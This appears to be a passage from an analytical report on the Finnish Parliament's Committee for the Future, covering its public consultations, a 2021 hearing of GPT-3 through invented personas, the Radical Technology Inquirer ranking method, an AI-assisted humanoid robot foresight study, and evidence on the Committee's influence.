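Most of the Committee's openness comes from events outside its formal meetings, such as seminars, workshops and online discussions. These go back to the first Committee, which held a televised discussion with members of the public in October 1994. The second permanent feature of this kind began in 1999, when the Committee picked 77 "experienced wise heads" from Finnish society. Four or five times a year, five or six of them were to introduce a topic, and anyone working in Parliament could then join the discussion. An earlier lecture series had left no time for discussion. The Committee later met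 in the regions and took part in a four-week internet debate on education.

Koskimaa and Raunio report that some of the Committee's more extravagant initiatives drew ridicule, and that people in Parliament did not think them suitable for ordinary committees. Their count of events and seminars shows no significant growth after 2003, although the Committee's use of the internet did change.

### The off-road traffic experiment

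In 2013 the Committee used an online platform to ask the public about the law on off-road traffic, which covers vehicles such as snowmobiles. It had prepared for this with a 2012 publication on crowdsourcing in policymaking. Participants proposed ideas for the law, which were then evaluated, and the Committee published a report on both stages in 2014.

The consultation was an unusual step for a committee that keeps away from legislation, because it concerned a law. The law was still being drafted, so there was no bill yet for any committee to handle. The Committee had no power over what the drafters did with the ideas.

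Off-road traffic was a reasonable subject for a first attempt, since people who drive, own land or live near the routes know things that officials in Helsinki may not. The same people also have strong interests in the result, and an open website attracts those who care most. Participants can raise problems and proposals that drafters have missed, but the number who back an idea is a poor measure of national opinion.

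The Committee did not make the method routine. In its EPTA entry, written during or shortly before the experiment, it called systematic hearings of citizens important but expensive, and offered to take part if Parliament decided to hold them on major bills. For a later report on the welfare state, the Committee combined online participation with expert hearings and commissioned studies. This is probably a better way to use online participation, because the other evidence can correct for who chose to take part.

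### Questioning a language model

The Committee heard GPT-3 in spring 2021 for a statement on EU foresight. The Parliament of Finland's press release of 9 April, *Committee for the Future heard AI probably as the first parliamentary committee* (2021), describes the meeting. Linturi, the technology expert who ran the experiment with Maria Höyssä, explains the setup in *Tekoälyn nykytila ja sovellukset, pääpaino tekstiä tuottavassa ja dialogisessa tekoälyssä* (2021).

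GPT-3 could only continue a text, one word at a time. To hold a conversation with it, Linturi and Höyssä used a program called Project December. They first described the situation and the character who would answer. The program sent this description to the model with the user's question, displayed the continuation as a reply, and sent the whole conversation again with each new question. They modelled one character, a technology entrepreneur called "Muskie", on Elon Musk and the other, "Saara", on Greta Thunberg.

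The experiment had three stages. First, the two experts practised with the model to learn which wordings worked. Next, they reworded questions that members had sent in advance and put them to the model. Finally, at the meeting, members asked questions aloud and later by chat. The experts typed these on a shared screen, and everyone discussed the replies. Most questions concerned the 2030 Agenda, for instance the causes of poverty and what technology could do about it.

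This was only loosely a hearing. Linturi describes a situation "resembling" an expert hearing and says the aim was to show how the model handled difficult subjects, not to get the best possible answers. Linturi also warns that the wording of a question always influences the reply, and attached the full conversations so that readers could check. The Committee reprinted them in a book, according to EPTA's *AI solutions now and in the future* (2022). The replies were weak evidence on poverty because they depended on an invented character and carefully chosen wording. The meeting was more useful as a demonstration, since it let members of Parliament work with a language model more than a year before such systems reached the general public.

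Joakim Strand, then the chair, called the meeting one of the most interesting ever. The Committee planned to commission a report written entirely by AI. A 2025 publication on humanoid robots describes its analysis as "AI assisted".

### The networks behind the hearings

With so little money, the Committee depends on other people's research. Its closest partner is the Finland Futures Research Centre, which began at almost the same time and for the same reason, the recession of the early 1990s. Besides supplying the permanent expert, the Centre was to help form a pool of professors to assist with studies, according to the Committee's plans for 2011–2015.

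Tutkas, a society of researchers and members of Parliament, is older than the Committee and helped shape it. In the 1980s, when Tiuri chaired Tutkas for a time, its members discussed the need for a parliamentary forum on the future. In June 1995, when the Committee did not exist, Tutkas proposed that Parliament take up technology assessment. A working group then recommended giving that task to a revived Committee. About half of all members of Parliament belonged to Tutkas in 2000, though only five to twenty came to a typical meeting.

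The Committee also belongs to the national foresight network and takes part in the group that coordinates it. The network links the Committee to the ministries and institutes that produce much of the material it reads. The Committee also represents Finland in the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment (EPTA) network, where parliaments share their technology studies.

In October 2022 the Committee brought together parliamentary committees for the future at the first World Summit in Helsinki. It asked a wide range of experts beforehand which questions such committees should consider together, and published the 30 replies (EPTA's *The most important future questions for the World Summit of the Committees* (2023)). Uruguay's parliament hosted a second summit in Montevideo in September 2023.

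The domestic network is small, and the same people appear in several roles. Pouru, Minkkinen and colleagues, from the Finland Futures Research Centre and the think tank Demos Helsinki, wrote the survey *Kansallinen ennakointi Suomessa 2020* (2020) for the government. Both organisations also gave evidence on the government's latest report, and Demos Helsinki sent four people. A list of possible witnesses in Parliament of Finland (2019) includes Vesa Koskimaa, who was studying the Committee with Tapio Raunio at about that time.

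Arter noticed in 2000 that the Committee and the government used largely the same experts, and thought this perhaps inevitable in a small country. Sharing experts makes cooperation easy but weakens the Committee as a check on the government's foresight, since the people who judge a report may have worked on it or hope to work on the next one. Foreign witnesses would be one remedy, but only one of the 58 people the Committee heard for its April 2026 report was from a foreign university, a professor from Greenland.

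## What does the Committee produce as Parliament's think tank, and is it used?

The Committee puts most of its effort into its own projects. On the Parliament of Finland's web page, it calls itself a think tank for futures, science and technology policy and describes these projects as its most important work.

Koskimaa and Raunio counted 76 Committee publications from 2000 to 2018. Sixty per cent had more than 50 pages, and 36 per cent had well over 100. The Committee often commissions the longer ones from outside experts and publishes them as books. The average length more than doubled, from about 60 pages in 2000–2004 to 135 in 2015–2018. The average number per year rose from two to 7.6 in 2010–2014 and then fell to 4.25. (The annual averages imply a total of 84 publications, not 76, so the counts are approximate.) The Committee's budget did not grow, and Koskimaa and Raunio think the extra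 output came from outside help.

A count of publications is only a rough measure, because the Committee's English-language list includes seminar reports and a collection of essays for Kauko Sipponen's 80th birthday as well as studies of genetic engineering and of Russia as a neighbour.

In the current term, the Committee has published a study of humanoid robots, four expert articles on children's digital lives, and a collection on fairness between generations whose title refers to ticking pension and care bombs. The Committee held a public hearing on the collection on 3 December 2025 (Parliament of Finland's *Pöytäkirja TuVP 48/2025 vp* (2025)). Three of the six people it heard came from interest groups for taxpayers, doctors and students, a far larger share than in the hearings for its April 2026 report.

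### From gene technology to a list of one hundred

After Parliament added technology assessment to the Committee's tasks in 1996, the Committee commissioned two studies from outside experts. A study of plant gene technology in food production came out in November 1997, according to Arter, and one on technology in teaching and learning followed in March 1998. The Committee returned to genetic engineering with a report in 2018–2020.

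Studies like these start from a technology that members already know is important. In 2012 the Committee decided to develop a method for following many technologies at once, including some that few people had noticed. The result was the Radical Technology Inquirer. Risto Linturi and two colleagues, including Osmo Kuusi, the Committee's former permanent expert, published the first list of 100 technologies in 2013. An English edition, *100 Opportunities for Finland and the World*, followed in 2014. Linturi reviewed the list in 2016 and carried out a much larger assessment with Kuusi in 2018.

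### How the Inquirer ranks technologies

Björkroth, Jussila and colleagues (2025), in *Humanoid robots from now to 2040’s*, describe the method in eleven phases. They come down to this:

1. Collect news of new technology. For the 2018 round, a Facebook group with more than 2,000 members did this.
2. Sort the material into 100 technologies, each of which would remove a particular bottleneck. For drones in 2018, the bottleneck was flight time and payload. Describe each technology as a general-purpose tool. A robot that can only dispense medicine is too narrow to count.
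3. Rate each technology's maturity from 1 (shown to be possible in theory) to 7 (competing products are reaching customers).
4. Divide society into 20 "value networks", such as passenger transport, health care and power structures. For each one, describe the dominant way of doing things and a challenger that new technology could make possible within 20 years. In passenger transport, the dominant way is the private car backed up by public transport, and the challenger is driverless transport sold as a service.
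5. Write short statements about what each technology might do in each network. The method calls these "weak signals".
6. Use the statements to score every technology in every network, which makes 2,000 scores.
7. Add up each technology's 20 scores and multiply the sum by its maturity.
8. Review the results with people who know the networks, draw out the policy questions, and compare the results with the previous round.

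The scores in step 6 follow a fixed scale, which refers to a country of about five million people.

| Points | Effect of the technology within one network |
|---|---|
| 0 | Insignificant |
| 1 | Concrete benefits that make the technology worth using |
| 3 | €10–100 million a year, or 5–50 million person-hours |
| 5 | €100–1,000 million a year, or 50–500 million person-hours |
| 10 | A transformation worth over €1 billion a year, or one that affects the weekly life of hundreds of thousands of people |
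| 20 | As for 10, and the technology is also necessary for the transformation or drastically increases it |

In the earlier rounds, researchers first worked out the possible effects, then checked them with stakeholders in workshops. A high total means that many industries have a reason to invest in a technology, so the researchers expect it to advance quickly and affect much of society, though the effects may not be good. The challenger in each network is a point of reference rather than a prediction. It shows where market forces might lead if policy does not change direction.

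The multiplication in step 7 combines two questions, how much change a technology would bring and how soon. A technology with 60 points that is already on sale (level 6) gets the same total, 360, as one with 120 points that exists only as a laboratory prototype (level 3). The total is a reasonable basis for deciding what Parliament should look at soon, but a poor guide to what will matter most in 20 years.

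The ranking's record is hard to judge. In 2018 it rated neural networks and deep learning highest for disruptive potential, which was a good choice, although deep learning was already well known by then. The same report's account of passenger transport mentioned plans to open the first Hyperloop passenger lines in the early 2020s, but none opened. The follow-up in step 8 shows which technologies have matured since the last round. Testing the ranking properly would also require checking whether the highest-scoring technologies changed society more than the others.

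### Humanoid robots as a trial for AI

A full round takes so much work that nobody had updated the list since 2018. The Committee therefore asked for proposals to try the method with generative AI on a single technology. A group at the University of Turku took this on with Linturi. They chose humanoid robots because preliminary scores showed the technology maturing fast. EPTA's description of the project, *AI-assisted technology foresight*, adds that robots in one network could share any skill one of them learned, quickly spreading it around the world.

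Two researchers first studied eleven robot projects by hand, five of them American and four Chinese. Linturi then described the kind of robot they expected by the late 2030s, one that would walk outdoors, use human tools, learn by imitation and cost €20,000–30,000. The team put such a robot at maturity level 5, up from level 3 in 2018. The rating is for a robot with all of these abilities, so it may look low given that the first humanoid robots were already on sale.

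Next, the team gave this description to a language model along with a description of each network. It ran OpenAI's o1 twice with the same prompt, which asked how the robots could serve the network's goals. The answers were mostly favourable, as one would expect from that question. For a third run, the team used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and asked for anything the earlier answers had missed, especially harms. Claude then gave the scores.

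The network for power structures, which covers administration and decision-making, shows how this worked. In the first two runs, the model suggested that robots could let people take part in decisions remotely and give under-represented communities a physical presence. The third run, which supplied 60% of the network's signals, produced signals about surveillance, covert influence and "automated oppression systems using humanoid enforcers".

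Claude gave the robots 10 points on the grounds that their impact would exceed €1 billion a year and affect the weekly lives of hundreds of thousands of people. It ruled out 20 points because other digital technology could bring about much of the same change without robots. At maturity level 5, the 10 points would add 50 to the robots' total. The team did not use the total, which is meaningful only in comparison with the totals of other technologies.

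The €1 billion is not based on a calculation. Claude's answer lists where the money would come from, such as lower administrative costs and automation, but doesn't estimate any of the amounts. Björkroth and colleagues describe the scores as directional rather than precise.

They conclude that humanoid robots will probably change all 20 networks significantly over the next 5 to 20 years, starting with manufacturing and logistics. In many of the networks, they see a danger of a growing divide between people with access to the robots and people without it. They also warn that social security could lose funding if contributions from employment fall, and that Europe has fallen behind the United States and China. They want Finland to start preparing immediately and to build skills in applying robots, much as it trained electronics engineers before it had an electronics industry.

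These are sensible concerns, and a ministry could use the 272 pages as a checklist. They are less useful for setting priorities, because if robots matter a great deal in every network, the scores give a minister little reason to start with one network rather than another.

The study's main claim about method is that carefully guided AI found more effects than experts had in earlier rounds, and that its scores nearly matched the team's own. The first part is plausible, because a language model can easily produce long lists. But a longer list is not necessarily more accurate, and the team left doubtful items in so that readers could judge the output themselves.

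The agreement on scores is weak evidence. The researchers kept adjusting their prompts until the results looked good and balanced to them, so some of the agreement came from the way they worked. They also skipped the review by outside stakeholders. Nearly everyone involved had a connection to the method or the Committee. Linturi had developed the method, Maria Höyssä works for the Committee, and Ville Vähämäki, the member of Parliament who chaired the steering group, had written a journal article about the method with both of them.

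In the foreword, Vähämäki proposes updating the whole list of 100 technologies with AI in 2026. Both models in the trial are now well out of date, so newer ones would probably do the work better, but they would not make up for the missing outside review.

### Who uses the work?

The best evidence on the Committee's influence comes from Koskimaa and Raunio's 2020 article. They conducted about 17 hours of interviews with four current or former chairs of the Committee, two other members, one official from the Prime Minister's Office and the senior officials of Parliament. They looked for the people who knew the Committee best. Such people are well placed to explain how it works but may well overrate its effects, and the article has no independent measure to check their accounts against.

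Even so, the interviewees did not claim much direct influence on Parliament. They said the Committee's reports rarely get much attention there, because few people have time for such detailed works and the reports are hard to connect with other business. They thought even a very good report sometimes has no effect, or has one only years later.

Interviewees believed more in the Committee's indirect influence. For example, a member who learns about an environmental problem in the Committee can take that knowledge to the Finance Committee. They also named reports on welfare reform, digital education and population whose ideas later appeared in government programmes. But a government could have picked up the same ideas elsewhere, especially since the Committee and the ministries consult many of the same experts.

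One interviewee said that the Committee's work is well known in the ministries, and that this matters more than public recognition because ministries prepare policy. But only one of the article's 14 interviewees came from the government side, and the evidence doesn't show how often officials open the reports or what they do with them.

### Four Prime Ministers

Koskimaa and Raunio also note that four of the six Prime Ministers appointed since 2000 had been members of the Committee. Antti Rinne, Sanna Marin and Petteri Orpo have taken office since their interviews. Their interviewees strongly emphasised the idea that the Committee raises future leaders.

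If the parties assigned the Committee's 17 seats at random each term, a member of Parliament who served three terms would have about a 23% chance of sitting on it at some point, or about 34% counting the nine alternates. Four out of six is well above either figure, though six people are a very small sample.

Committee seats are not assigned at random, however, so the Committee may attract ambitious politicians with broad interests more than it produces them. Jyrki Katainen, Prime Minister from 2011 to 2014, entered Parliament in his twenties and told Arter that he had actively wanted the Committee's "intellectual, value-oriented work". A young politician like that might well have become Prime Minister without serving on it.

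Their actions in office are better evidence of the Committee's influence. According to Koskimaa and Raunio, Juha Sipilä, who became Prime Minister in 2015, started policies on themes he had worked on as a Committee member from 2011 to 2014. Katainen, who chaired the Committee from 2003 to 2007, said that it had significantly affected his later political priorities, and one interviewee confirmed this. Katainen was speaking at the Committee's 25th anniversary celebration, so he may have overstated its effect. Still, these two cases make it fairly likely that membership shaped what some leaders worked on, even if it did little to help them reach office.

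### Built to inform

The same two researchers took a more favourable approach in a later article in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*. Koskimaa and Raunio (2024), in *Political Institutions and Long-Term Policymaking*, call the Committee the most institutionalised and influential foresight unit in any legislature. From its experience they draw three ways in which such a committee could improve policy:

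- by broadening and strengthening the national network of people who do foresight
- by making the government's own foresight more transparent and accountable
- by bringing the public into the work, which gives it more legitimacy

The framework is presented as preliminary, and it describes what a committee could achieve rather than how much this one has achieved. It suggests that readership is an incomplete measure of a committee's effect, because a hearing where officials have to defend their scenarios may improve those scenarios even if nobody finishes the resulting report.

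The Committee is usually defended in similar terms against the charge that it is a harmless sideshow. Many of the 2019 interviewees said that it was never meant to be an ordinary legislative committee, and that its job was to spot broad trends and raise awareness of them. In its entry in the EPTA table, the Committee calls its powers "adequate and very permissive" and warns against losing its think-tank character by routinely taking on legal matters.

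The defence works against the complaint that the Committee has no power, but less well against the complaint that few people read its reports, because raising awareness requires readers. The Committee also made it harder to attract them by publishing longer and longer reports.

In October 2026 the Committee released an audiobook of its 2025 report on children's digital lives, according to Demokraatti's *Eduskunnan tulevaisuusvaliokunta julkaisi äänikirjan lasten ja nuorten digiarjesta* (2026). Lotta Hamari, a Social Democrat on the Committee who chairs the steering group behind it, said that Parliament and especially the Committee publish a lot of good information and reports, but that these often get little attention. The Committee used AI to help produce the recording and counts it as an AI pilot.

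An audiobook might reach parents and teachers who would never look for a parliamentary publication. It seems less likely to help with members of Parliament, who lack time and have trouble connecting the reports to the decisions they face. In June 2025, the same steering group had already taken a more direct approach by recommending a ban on phones for the whole school day, which a politician can act on without reading four expert articles.

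Interviews by Sitra suggest that there is demand for the Committee's work. Decision-makers named a lack of information about future effects as one of the main obstacles to long-term decisions, along with built-in short-termism and a lack of trust between parties (Solovjew-Wartiovaara 2026, *Vaikeiden valintojen vaalikausi häämöttää*). The Committee has published information about the future for three decades, so decision-makers may lack information about the particular choices they face, which broad studies of a whole technology or generation seldom provide.

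The Committee is now trying to change the rules for those choices. One of its steering groups has drafted a "generational responsibility act". The Committee called the draft good and said it hoped for a member's bill on the matter (Parliament of Finland's *Pöytäkirja TuVP 29/2026 vp* (2026)), since it cannot introduce one itself. It also proposed a resolution in favour of such an act, so that decision-makers would systematically consider the rights and well-being of future generations (Parliament of Finland's *Punkt i protokollet PR 56/2026 rd* (2026)). Sitra has taken up the same cause in a November 2026 memo, which argues that Finland needs to strengthen fairness between generations in its decision-making (summarised in Solovjew-Wartiovaara's *Lapset ja nuoret perivät päätösten seuraukset* (2026)). If Parliament passed such an act, ministries would have to find out how their proposals affect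 people decades from now, which might give them a practical reason to read the Committee's reports.
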